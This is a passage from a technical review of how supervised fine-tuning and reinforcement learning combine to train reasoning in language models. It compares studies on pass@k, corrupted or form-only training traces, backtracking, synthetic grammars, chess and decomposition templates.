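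### Many solutions per question, and lost general ability

The question collection averages 23 solutions per question. Bansal and colleagues normally used one, chosen at random, because they think developers can rarely get more. When they used all of them, SFT alone beat direct RL on pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT followed by RL had the best pass@1. Different solutions to the same question can teach the model several methods, including ones it would seldom find by itself.

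So SFT looked weak in the main comparison partly because the model had so few solutions to imitate. Whether 23 is a realistic number of solutions depends on the developer. A laboratory with a strong model can sample as many as it wants. DeepSeek, for example, built R1's cold-start data by sampling several R1-Zero traces per prompt.

On six benchmarks outside mathematics, SFT lowered the model's scores by 4 to 8 points on average, whether the training data had one solution per question or many. Direct RL left the scores almost unchanged. Some of this difference may come from the settings, since SFT used a learning rate 40 times as high as RL's, and only RL had a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point.

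Bansal and colleagues also combined RL and SFT by applying the average of an RL update and an SFT update at each step. Among the methods with one solution per question, this gave the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint and preserved the model's general ability. Its pass@1 was lower than that of direct RL or SFT alone, so it would be more suitable for a developer who can sample and check many answers than for one who needs a single reliable answer.

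### The dispute over sharpening

If RL only sharpens a model, making it more reliable on problems it can already solve, then any new ability has to come from pretraining or SFT. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, sampling many answers to each question. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at pass@128.

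A model given hundreds of attempts may sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest GSM8K questions that the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had solved 25 of these questions and had written at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. The researchers also tested whether the gap arose only because the RL-trained model's answers were less varied. Raising that model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap.

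SFT on a stronger model's traces had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher model can give another model new ways of reasoning, while current RL methods cannot. Their evidence about RL is less direct. To show that the base model could already produce the RL-trained model's solutions, they measured the probability the base model assigned to those solutions, but only for two competition problems.

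*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve if training runs long enough. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, point to ProRL's gains on synthetic reasoning tasks that base models do badly on. However, *The Invisible Leash?* found that the questions a later ProRL model could no longer solve outnumbered those it had newly learned to solve. These findings are compatible, since a model can improve on some tasks and get worse on others.

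Bansal and colleagues propose that sharpening comes from the SFT stage. In their GSM8K example, SFT raised pass@32 a good deal, and RL then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. When they ran RL on the same checkpoint without SFT, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. They suggest that after SFT the model had already seen solutions to the same questions, so there was little left to discover through RL.

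From 10 billion tokens onwards, pass@32 was about the same after direct RL as after SFT-then-RL, so SFT didn't leave the model able to solve fewer questions. SFT had produced most of the improvement before RL began, so RL had less to add.

The explanation also fails as a general rule. Yue and colleagues' math models went through RL without an SFT stage, and they still fell behind their base models. ProRL reports expansion, although it started from a model that had been through SFT. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts and some of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed only beyond that point. Another part may come from the use of Qwen2.5, which was probably pretrained on some SFT-like data, although Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B.

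### Problems just beyond the pretraining range

Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed an experiment in which the same model could show both effects. They generated arithmetic word problems about zoo animals, schools and film festivals, and measured difficulty by the number of operations needed. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. Each problem came with a step-by-step solution, so there was no separate SFT stage. A response counted as correct only if the answer and every required step were right.

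Before RL, the model solved nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128), some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. Each RL run then used GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one range of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range was used for training. On harder problems, training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. When the training problems were all easy or all very hard, the reward soon stopped rising.

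Thus RL sharpened the model on problems that pretraining had covered and expanded what it could do just beyond them. Zhang and colleagues think this resolves the dispute, because Yue and colleagues tested mostly on standard math and programming problems, which released models have seen a lot of. This probably explains a good part of the disagreement. However, pass@128 on the familiar problems was already close to 100% and could hardly rise, and such a ceiling doesn't explain why Yue and colleagues' models got worse at large $k$.

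A second experiment measured how much pretraining on a new subject a model needs before RL can teach it. Pretraining included zoo problems of every difficulty but only the simplest school problems, those with two operations. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, with 2 to 20 operations. RL failed to teach school problems when they made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining. At 1%, or about 100 million tokens, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. This 1% threshold isn't universal, since 0.1% was enough for strong results in another run where the school problems in pretraining covered the full range of difficulty.

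Zhang and colleagues also made the comparison that Bansal and colleagues' experiments lack, between imitation and RL at equal compute. They converted the cost of RL into an equivalent number of pretraining tokens:

$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\, N\, r\, L$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $r$ the number of rollouts per question, and $L$ the sequence length in tokens. With 102,400 questions, 6 rollouts and 2,048 tokens, RL takes as much compute as training on 2.1 billion tokens of text. They then divided fixed compute budgets between RL and mid-training on worked solutions. Both stages used mostly problems of 11 to 14 operations.

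On problems in that range, the best pass@1 came from spending 80% of the budget on mid-training and 20% on RL. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the reverse split gave the best pass@1, and combining the stages beat RL alone by 10.8%. However, RL alone reached the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems with budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more.

Mid-training in this experiment is effectively SFT, so the results are good evidence that an SFT stage before RL can save compute when correct solutions are available. They also suggest that a developer with a large budget who cares about the hardest problems should keep that stage short.

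### A language in which every step can be checked

Zhang and colleagues trained their model on complete solutions before RL began. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, gave their model less to learn from before RL. They invented a language of 20 letters in which a letter can expand into certain fixed strings, and each of those strings can contract back into its letter.

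Suppose the rules let a expand to bc, b to dff, and c to ae. The word bae then contracts to a in two steps:

1. Replace ae with c, which turns bae into bc.
2. Replace bc with a.

A macro contraction does both at once, writing bae → a on one line. A parallel contraction combines steps that don't depend on each other, such as dffae → bc, which replaces dff and ae together. Both are valid shortcuts. Because the rules are fully known, a program can check whether any line the model writes is a single step, a valid shortcut or an error.

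Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small transformer on random chains of single steps, with no goal and no shortcuts. For RL, they expanded one letter into a long word and rewarded the model for getting back to that letter. The reward did not depend on whether the steps in between were legal, so the model could also earn it by taking illegal steps.

Responses could have at most 256 tokens. At difficulty level 1, a solution in single steps fits within the limit. At each higher level, it needs one more step than at the level before, so the model has to find shortcuts. The researchers tested the pretrained model on 16 new problems per level, with up to 1,024 attempts at each:

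| Attempts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.25% |
| 256 | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 13.75% |
| 1,024 | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |

After RL, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although its RL training had included only levels 1 to 3. During RL, it first improved at single steps. Macro contractions began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions increased later. By the end, the model had used most of its macros before, so it had built up a stock of methods rather than relying on chance discoveries.

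This is strong evidence that RL can expand a model's abilities without SFT or worked solutions to the task, but the token limit makes the contrast with the pretrained model starker. The pretrained model knew the single steps and may have failed at the higher levels because it ran out of tokens. RL taught it to solve those problems in fewer tokens, which is a new skill, but the experiment doesn't show that the pretrained model would still have failed with a longer limit.

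### Why copying successful attempts was not enough

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, which, like STaR, trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, while RL kept improving it and ended with much better results on the hardest problems.

Rejection fine-tuning did not suffer from a lack of exploration. The model tried plenty of shortcuts, but most of them were illegal. If an attempt contains an illegal step and still ends with the right letter, rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the whole attempt. GRPO also uses the failures. Suppose $n$ of $G$ rollouts succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Ignoring details such as the KL penalty, GRPO makes that step more common if

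$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n} > 0$$

and less common if the difference is negative. Take a group of four with two successes and two failures. An illegal step that appears in one success and both failures scores 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning sees only the successes and reinforces it.

SFT can teach a model new methods from a better model's solutions, as the fine-tuned Qwen model showed, but SFT on the model's own successful solutions also preserves the bad steps in them.

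### Which pretraining made the shortcuts possible

The researchers then changed the pretraining text. Their generator gave contractions extra weight whenever a word allowed both expansions and contractions. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, the chance of choosing the contraction is 1/4 with equal weights and 4/7 with their usual weight of 4. A higher weight makes contractions more common and more likely to follow one another.

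With low weights, RL never reliably produced shortcuts. To find out whether the number of contractions or their order was responsible, Abdulsalam and colleagues generated a control text with about as many contractions as text with a weight of 2, but with fewer of them in succession. A model pretrained on the control text did about as badly as one pretrained with equal weights. Pretraining therefore had to include steps carried out one after another, not just individual steps, even though none of the chains in it was an attempt to solve anything.

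This result agrees with the Llama experiments, in which text showing someone working through a problem prepared a model for RL better than other mathematical text. It is also better controlled, because the two grammar texts used the same rules and nearly the same share of contractions.

### The same test on a released model

Finally, Abdulsalam and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-4B. The task was to simplify a circuit of logic gates, and a macro removed several gates in one line. For example, B XOR B is always false, so A XOR (B XOR B) reduces to A. Qwen3-4B may already have learned such identities, so the researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens. They then used SFT to train it on what the tokens meant and how to remove one gate at a time. None of the SFT examples contained the macros they were looking for.

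After SFT, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the token limit. It rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at the four harder levels within 16 attempts. A program confirmed that every step was valid.

The model also used a shortcut that RL had never required, correctly reducing X OR (Y XOR Y) to X in 7 of the 9 circuits that allowed it. This shortcut closely resembles the ones the model had practised. The model did not use a less similar shortcut, reducing (X AND Y) OR X to X, in any of 11 circuits, so the new skill did not generalize far.

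This run shows that RL can expand a model's abilities after SFT, which is another exception to Bansal and colleagues' explanation. The model had learned the individual steps from the SFT examples, and it learned to combine them during RL. Because the run began with SFT, it doesn't test whether RL could have succeeded without it.

### Chess, from human games to RL

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess to study how pretraining affects later RL. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on chess puzzles with SFT and RL. A model earned a reward only if it found every correct move.

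To make the SFT traces, a pretrained model generated several possible continuations of the game, and a program listed them, followed by the best one. The traces contained no human explanations. SFT on these traces gave a lower pass@1 than SFT on the solutions alone. For the larger models, it gave a higher pass@16, so the traces helped the models find a wider range of correct moves. Shen and colleagues used traces before every RL run, so their results do not show how direct RL would have done or whether the traces still helped after RL.

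Their main result is a formula for pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty after RL:

$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - 20\big)$$

$L_{\text{pt}}$ is the model's loss at the end of pretraining, $N$ its number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the compute spent on RL. The first term is the expected score after $10^{20}$ operations of RL. The second gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, which was larger for models pretrained on more text. Ranking the models by pretraining loss predicted their ranking after RL almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value.

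With a small total budget, the best plan was to spend nearly all of it on pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. This is consistent with Bansal and colleagues' success with early RL at 4 billion tokens. They let RL run until it stopped helping, so it could work even if the compute would have been better spent on pretraining.

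In the larger chess models, RL raised pass@1 but left pass@16 nearly flat, as the sharpening view predicts. Shen and colleagues looked at the probabilities of individual moves to find out why. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. Pass@16 can therefore stay flat even when RL finds new correct moves, because losses elsewhere offset them.

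In a repeat of the analysis with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, the checkpoints with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster. Every run also included an SFT stage, as before.

### When RL expands what a model can solve

Set side by side, these experiments suggest that a preceding SFT stage is a poor guide to whether RL will expand a model's abilities.

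| Experiment | SFT before RL | What earlier training covered | Effect of RL at many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, mathematics | No | Probably many similar problems | Fell below the base model |
| Bansal and colleagues, direct RL | No | General mathematics | Pass@32 rose |
| Bansal and colleagues, SFT-then-RL | Yes | Solutions to the same questions | Pass@32 fell slightly |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2 to 10 operations | No separate stage | Solutions of the same difficulty | Pass@128 stayed flat |
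| Zhang and colleagues, 11 to 20 operations | No separate stage | Solutions to easier problems | Pass@128 rose with suitable practice |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues, grammar | No | Single steps | New problems solved |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues, circuits | Yes | Single steps | New problems solved |
| Shen and colleagues, larger chess models | Yes | Games and similar puzzles | Pass@16 stayed nearly flat |

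RL expanded the models' abilities most clearly when earlier training had supplied the parts of a solution but not the whole. This pattern comes from comparing very different experiments, and the entries in the third column are partly judgement, especially for released models. A direct test would vary how much of each solution the SFT examples reveal and keep everything else the same.

Scale is the largest uncertainty. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on about 300 times as much text as Bansal and colleagues' model, so it will have learned the parts of far more solutions. This should make direct RL easier, as R1-Zero's success suggests. The difference in scale also means the exact thresholds, such as 4 billion tokens or 1% of the text, probably won't carry over. Bansal and colleagues' pretraining mix contained more mathematics than ordinary web text, which may have made RL work unusually early.

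The tasks are also narrow. Chess puzzles and the invented language have exact rules, and a program can check each step, whereas a proof or a scientific argument may have no fixed list of legal steps to combine. The SFT solutions in Bansal and colleagues' experiments were at most about 1,000 tokens long, so their comparison is weak evidence about long cold-start traces full of false starts and corrections. Results also differ between small models, and direct RL did badly in another experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, which the next section covers.

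## Experiments that corrupt or strip down the reasoning traces

Bansal and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model did about as well on GSM8K with direct RL as with SFT before RL. In another experiment on GSM8K, a model of the same size did far worse without SFT, and fine-tuning it on eight incorrect sums before RL doubled its score.

The second result comes from experiments in which researchers damage the traces before SFT to find out which part RL uses. A trace has a layout, a method and particular calculations, and in ordinary training data all three are correct. Gandhi and colleagues separated them on a small scale by priming Llama with wrong Countdown solutions, and later experiments do so more systematically.

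### Six kinds of mistake

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used OLMo-2-1B, an open base model from the Allen Institute for AI. To make the errors they introduced realistic, they read the reasoning behind 601 wrong answers from a lightly trained version of the model. Six types of mistake covered 94% of the wrong answers.

A program then put one mistake into a correct GSM8K solution and recalculated the later steps. In one problem, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students have black hair, and six students have both. The correct solution is 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3/2 = 18. The program produced these variants:

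| Mistake | Changed step | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 6 × 2 = 10.41722 | 15.626 |
| Number from nowhere | 8 × 2 = 16 | 24 |
| Wrong operator | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
| Right number, wrong place | 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
| Extra step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 | 108 |
| Forgotten step | 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

Misra and colleagues put the mistake in either the first or the last equation and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the training examples. They also varied whether the error was in the trace, the final answer, or both. Including the uncorrupted set, there were 361 SFT configurations. Each fine-tuned model then went through the same GRPO training on the original questions with correct answers.

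Most results are pass@2 scores. After SFT alone, accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean traces to an average of 13.8% when every example was corrupted. After RL, accuracy was about 60% at every level of corruption. The worst of the 361 configurations finished only 1.8 points below the clean one.

One SFT model scored just 0.04% before RL, so RL should have had almost nothing to reward. At that rate, about one in 600 groups of eight rollouts would contain a success, or some 60 groups in a run of 40,000 steps. The model had probably learned to write a correct trace followed by a wrong answer, since that kind of corruption lowered SFT accuracy the most. If so, RL only had to teach it to give the answer its trace had reached. A few lucky successes could be enough to teach this, because it helps on every question.

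The other corrupted traces were also less damaged than "100% corruption" suggests. Each contained one inserted mistake and the errors that followed from it, while the wording, the order of the steps and most of the operations stayed correct. A model could still learn how to break a word problem into steps from them.

Accuracy after SFT did not predict accuracy after RL, with correlations between −0.06 and 0 for every pass@k, partly because the corrupted configurations differed so little after RL. Misra and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to filter synthetic traces so strictly for errors in intermediate steps. That seems reasonable when the RL rewards are reliable, as they were here, but riskier when they aren't, because Rahman and colleagues' Llama handled mostly wrong labels only after it had learned both mathematics and long reasoning traces.

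*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of a simple learner that makes six yes-or-no decisions in a row. SFT corrects each decision separately, while RL gives a reward only if all six are right. Even with 30% of the SFT labels wrong, SFT-then-RL beat RL alone at every compute budget tested, though noisier labels shifted the best division of compute towards RL.

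### Eight wrong sums

Misra and colleagues then removed the word problems from SFT altogether. They wrote three-line "form-only" traces that show only the layout of a response. In one, the question is "What is 655 + 115?", and the reasoning and the answer both contain the incorrect sum 26. Tags mark the question and the reasoning, and "####" marks the answer. Another version of the traces used correct sums.

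They fine-tuned the base model on 8 to 256 of these traces and ran the usual RL on GSM8K.

| SFT before RL | Pass@2 after RL (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0 |
| Full set of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7 |
| Eight correct sums | 60.9 |
| Eight wrong sums | 69.3 |
| Best set of correct sums, any size | 69.8 |

The model can't have learned to solve word problems from eight examples with false arithmetic. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT provides the structure of a response (form) and RL provides the reasoning that makes the answer right (function).

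The results in the table may also be noisy. Eight wrong sums gave a result 8.4 points better than eight correct ones, and there is no obvious reason why false arithmetic should help. Misra and colleagues don't report the number of random seeds, and their figures appear to come from one run per setting. The test has 1,319 questions, so the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But with their settings, SFT on eight examples means only eight updates, and the result may depend a lot on which examples the model saw and how well it learned the layout. The 69.3% is also the best result from the six sets of wrong sums.

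More than that one run supports their broader finding that form-only traces beat full solutions. Eleven of the twelve form-only sets appear to have led to higher accuracy than any of the 361 GSM8K configurations. Misra and colleagues suspect that SFT on thousands of solutions confines the model to one style of solving and limits what RL can explore. Zeng and colleagues' Mistral model fits that explanation, since it finished lower after more SFT on short solutions. But the full solutions differ from the sums in quantity as well as content, since SFT on them took about 7,000 updates. Fine-tuning on eight full GSM8K solutions would show which difference matters.

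### Where form is enough

The claim about function leaves out pretraining. OLMo-2-1B solved 22% of GSM8K questions on a single attempt before any of this training, so RL started with a model that had a working method and sometimes used it. Misra and colleagues' results don't show whether RL made the model use that method more reliably or enabled it to solve questions it couldn't solve before.

Tsilivis and colleagues also found that a small number of examples with written steps helped a lot when they trained Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K. When none of the SFT examples contained steps, RL produced a model that generalised from only two of the checkpoints they tried. When 1% contained steps, responses grew longer and accuracy rose from almost every checkpoint. Larger shares worked consistently. The researchers attribute part of this to what Llama had learned in pretraining.

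Gandhi and colleagues' Llama needed examples of search, not just of the right format, to do well at Countdown. It rarely backtracked to begin with, whereas OLMo had presumably been trained on many solved word problems. A minimal SFT stage seems to work when the model can already use a method and only needs to learn to use it in a form that the checker accepts.

### How much backtracking to show

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, looked at tasks where the starting model had no reliable method. They took three kinds of puzzle:

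- ARC-1D, in which the model infers a rule that changes one row of colored cells into another
- Countdown
- Sudoku

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 1.8% of the ARC-1D puzzles, 0.4% of the Countdown puzzles and no Sudokus.

For Countdown and Sudoku, a search program built a tree of possible steps. The path straight to the solution gave a trace with no backtracks. To add a backtrack, the researchers inserted a wrong branch, a comment that it had failed, and a return to the last valid step. In one Countdown trace with a target of 124, the steps so far have reached 200. The next step subtracts 47 to get 153, and a comment says that this doesn't lead to the solution. The trace then returns to 200 and subtracts 76. For ARC-1D, the program tried a wrong rule from a hand-written list before the right one.

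The models went through SFT on traces with a fixed number of backtracks and then RL. These are their accuracies on new puzzles, with "Qwen" short for Qwen2.5-Instruct and "Llama" for Llama-3.2-Instruct:

| Backtracks in each SFT trace | ARC-1D, Qwen 3B (%) | Countdown, Qwen 3B (%) | Sudoku, Qwen 3B (%) | Sudoku, Qwen 7B (%) | Sudoku, Llama 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SFT on traces | 23.4 | 47.9 | 0.0 | – | – |
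| 0 | 90.1 | 38.9 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 86.9 | 69.7 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| 2 (5 for Sudoku) | 86.1 | 60.8 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| 3 (10 for Sudoku) | 84.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

The best number of backtracks was zero for ARC-1D, one for Countdown and five or ten for Sudoku. For the first two tasks, it was the same across all three models. Cai and colleagues argue that a long solution is rarely correct at every step, so a model that can detect a mistake and return to an earlier position is more likely to succeed. On an easier puzzle, backtracking mostly adds text and another opportunity for error.

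This is plausible, but three tasks are weak evidence for a rule about difficulty. ARC-1D was hardly easier than Countdown, judging by the starting model's accuracy. The smaller Qwen model also scored zero on Sudoku with one backtrack and with ten, which looks more like failed training runs than a smooth rise and fall in accuracy around five. The evidence that one backtrack works best on Countdown is stronger. A newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored 47.6% with one backtrack and between 29% and 35% with none, two or three.

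In the Countdown column, a poorly chosen first stage can also be worse than none. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.9% with direct RL but 38.9% when RL followed SFT on solutions without backtracks. Those solutions were correct, but like the shortest paths in Wei and Kim's maze, they contained no recovery from a dead end. After training, the model trained on solutions without backtracks wrote an average of 109 tokens per puzzle, compared with 796 for the one trained on solutions with a single backtrack. A trace with one backtrack is far shorter than 796 tokens, so RL seems to have increased backtracking well beyond what the examples contained.

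In Sudoku and ARC-1D, by contrast, SFT supplied some of the function too. Direct RL on Sudoku stalled at a reward of 0.1, which the model earned for correct formatting alone, so it had already learned the form without SFT. In ARC-1D, the traces probably taught the hand-written rules as well as a way of searching among them, which would explain why even the worst SFT set led to over 80% accuracy.

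Cai and colleagues also tried the idea on MATH with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger model rewrote the standard solutions to include one error and a recovery. This raised final accuracy from 20.8% to 25.7%, though the rewriting may have improved the solutions in other ways.

### Wrong traces, and traces for the wrong question

Cai and colleagues also tested whether the traces had to be correct. They trained a model directly with RL on each of eight tasks, sampled its responses to new problems, and separated those with right answers from those with wrong ones. They then fine-tuned the original model on one set or the other and ran RL. For Sudoku, there were no responses with right answers to use. On the other tasks, wrong traces generally changed performance in the same direction as correct ones. The one exception was a logic puzzle about self-referential statements. On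 Countdown with a 7-billion-parameter model, the two versions' final scores differed by three points.

A wrong trace of this kind still addresses its question. For example, a failed Countdown attempt uses the given numbers, combines them with legal operations and compares the results with the target. RL can then make the successful combinations more common. The next section describes a related test on human-written traces, a quarter of which were wrong.

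Shuffling the traces did much more damage. Cai and colleagues took their best backtracking traces and paired each question with the trace and answer from a different question. On Countdown and ARC-1D, the model gained negligible reward over the first 60 to 80 updates and then stopped improving. In one Countdown response, the model reached 933 in its trace and wrote that this matched the problem, but then gave as its answer an unrelated expression that equals −1,377. The model had learned the style of a solution but not how to connect it to the numbers in the question.

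Because the answers moved along with the traces, this experiment doesn't show whether the mismatched traces or the mismatched answers stopped learning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using records of a standard search algorithm, A*, as the traces. In one version, they paired each maze with the search record of a different maze but kept the original maze's correct path as the answer.

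| Training data | Paths correct before RL (%) | Paths correct after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct path, no trace | 10.0 | – |
| Correct path and matching trace | 79.9 | 89.6 |
| Correct path, trace from another maze | 83.3 | 99.5 |

So RL can work well on a model whose traces are unrelated to the question, as long as its answers are related to it. Cai and colleagues most likely failed because their model had learned to give answers that belonged to other questions. Its success rate was then close to zero, so RL had almost no successes to reinforce.

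The content of a trace can still matter. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, made the same swap with synthetic word problems and small models trained from scratch, without RL. The model trained on irrelevant traces solved 82% of problems of the lengths seen in training, but most of those needed few steps. On problems with 15 operations, it solved 20%, compared with 99% for a model trained on matching traces and 25% for one trained without traces.

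The answer probably depends more on the written working in the word problems than in the mazes. A network may be able to find a path from the map while it writes irrelevant text, but it can add and multiply through 15 dependent steps much more easily if it can write down the intermediate results. Puduppully and colleagues found that even partly scrambled working helped. With the tokens in the first 30% of the sentences in random order, the model still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems.

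### Two results at 1 billion parameters

Results for direct RL on GSM8K conflict. Misra and colleagues' model reached 35% without SFT and 61 to 70% with it, while Bansal and colleagues found no such gap once their model had been trained on 10 billion tokens. In a third study, Patel and colleagues ran GRPO on OLMo-2-1B with three seeds, either directly or after 20 to 300 steps of SFT on 747 GSM8K solutions. With direct RL, the reward stayed near zero at first, whereas the fine-tuned versions improved sooner.

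| | Misra and colleagues | Bansal and colleagues | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Released OLMo-2-1B | Their own 1B model, up to 50 billion tokens | Released OLMo-2-1B, compressed to 4 bits |
| Questions for RL | 7,473 | About 80,000 | About 6,700 |
| Rollouts per question | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| Batch size | 4 | 512 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000003 | 0.000001 | 0.00002 |
| Longest response (tokens) | 512 | 2,048 | 768 |
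| Reward for format alone | None mentioned | 0.1 | None |
| Main measure | Pass@2 | Pass@1, 8 and 32 | Reward on 128 test questions |
| Direct RL compared with SFT-then-RL | Far behind | Level from 10 billion tokens | Slower to start |

Misra and colleagues' direct-RL model trailed the form-only models at both pass@1 and pass@32, but the size of the gap depended on the metric. It was 39 points behind at pass@1 and less than 10 points behind at pass@32, where it reached 80.1%. The model could therefore solve most of the questions, but not reliably.

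Pretraining is also an unlikely explanation. Bansal and colleagues used a high-quality part of OLMo-2's training mixture, so the released model had probably read similar material. Their model improved from a 2% success rate, while Misra and colleagues' base model began at 22%. If that base model did as well under the RL prompt and all questions were equally hard, 86% of its groups of eight answers would have contained both right and wrong ones.

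Format is a better candidate explanation. Misra and colleagues' checker accepts an answer only if it is in exactly the right place after the four hash signs, and they describe the responses from direct RL as poorly formatted. A base model may also solve the problem but lose credit because it runs on into another question. Eight examples with wrong sums still show the model where to put the answer and when to stop. Bansal and colleagues' model could learn this from its format bonus.

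However, a reward for correct answers should also teach the format, because only properly formatted answers earn it. Patel and colleagues offer further evidence that format is not the whole explanation. Their prompt specified the format of the last line, and before training the model often followed that format but got the answer wrong. Direct RL still started slowly. Their 4-bit model may have been weaker than the others, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

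The amount of training could explain why Misra and colleagues' model never fully learned the format. They used 320,000 responses (40,000 steps with eight rollouts each), while Bansal and colleagues' settings give about 26 million (ten passes through 80,000 questions with 32 rollouts each). The number of rollouts per question probably matters less, since Bansal and colleagues got similar final accuracy with 5 and with 64 when they ran direct RL on OLMo-2-1B, though those runs kept the large batch. A small training run can't be the whole explanation, because Misra and colleagues trained until accuracy levelled off and the same settings worked well after eight sums. But the run may have been too small for a model that didn't already know the format.

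An unlucky seed is also possible, though Bansal and colleagues saw no such failures after 10 billion tokens of pretraining.

The simplest test is to rescore Misra and colleagues' direct-RL responses with a checker that accepts a correct answer in any format. If accuracy rose from 35% to about 60%, formatting would explain most of the gap. A fuller experiment would start from the released OLMo-2-1B, with and without SFT on the eight sums, and run RL with and without the format bonus at both batch sizes, using several seeds and the same number of rollouts in every run. If the bonus alone let direct RL match RL after SFT, a small change to the reward could replace the SFT stage for this model and task. If direct RL still stalled with the bonus and the larger batch, the model must be learning something besides the format from the eight sums.

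## Human-written solution procedures and the consistency of reasoning

A decomposition template shows a model how to work through a particular kind of problem by prescribing the same steps for every solution. Eight incorrect arithmetic examples can show a model where to put its reasoning and its answer, but not how to work through the problem. Developers can build the template's steps into SFT traces, use them to steer the responses a model samples during RL, or put them in the prompt.

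Templates are meant to make reasoning more consistent, which can mean that a model goes through the same steps on every question, gives the same answer whenever it gets the same question, or writes steps that support its answer. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a model that answers "no" to everything never contradicts itself, and one that follows a checklist perfectly may still read the wrong year off a table.

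Consistent answers are also weak evidence that a template has worked, because RL makes answers more consistent anyway by raising accuracy. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right with probability $p$, two independent samples agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Raising $p$ from 0.7 to 0.9 raises agreement from 58% to 82%, regardless of the steps the model takes.

### Matching two figures in an annual report

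Pang and colleagues studied templates most directly. They call a task patterned if one procedure $\mathcal{P}$ works for every question and only the content $C_i$ changes, so the answer is $y_i = f(\mathcal{P}, C_i)$. In an adaptive task, the solver must choose or adjust the procedure for each question. They count fact-checking, rule-based classification and extracting data from documents as patterned, and competition mathematics, programming contests and planning as adaptive. The boundary is blurry, since they also count routine algebra as patterned, and a vague enough procedure ("understand, plan, solve, check") fits almost any task.

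Their main task is to decide whether two numbers in financial documents state the same fact. One example comes from the 2024 annual report of the mining company BHP. A table gives 1,257,674 treasury shares in its 2024 column, and a sentence elsewhere gives 1,257,674 treasury shares as at 30 June 2024. The template has four steps:

1. Find each number in its context. One is in the "Treasury shares" row of a table and the other is in a sentence.
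2. Work out what each number means. Both count treasury shares, one at the end of the 2024 financial year and one on 30 June 2024.
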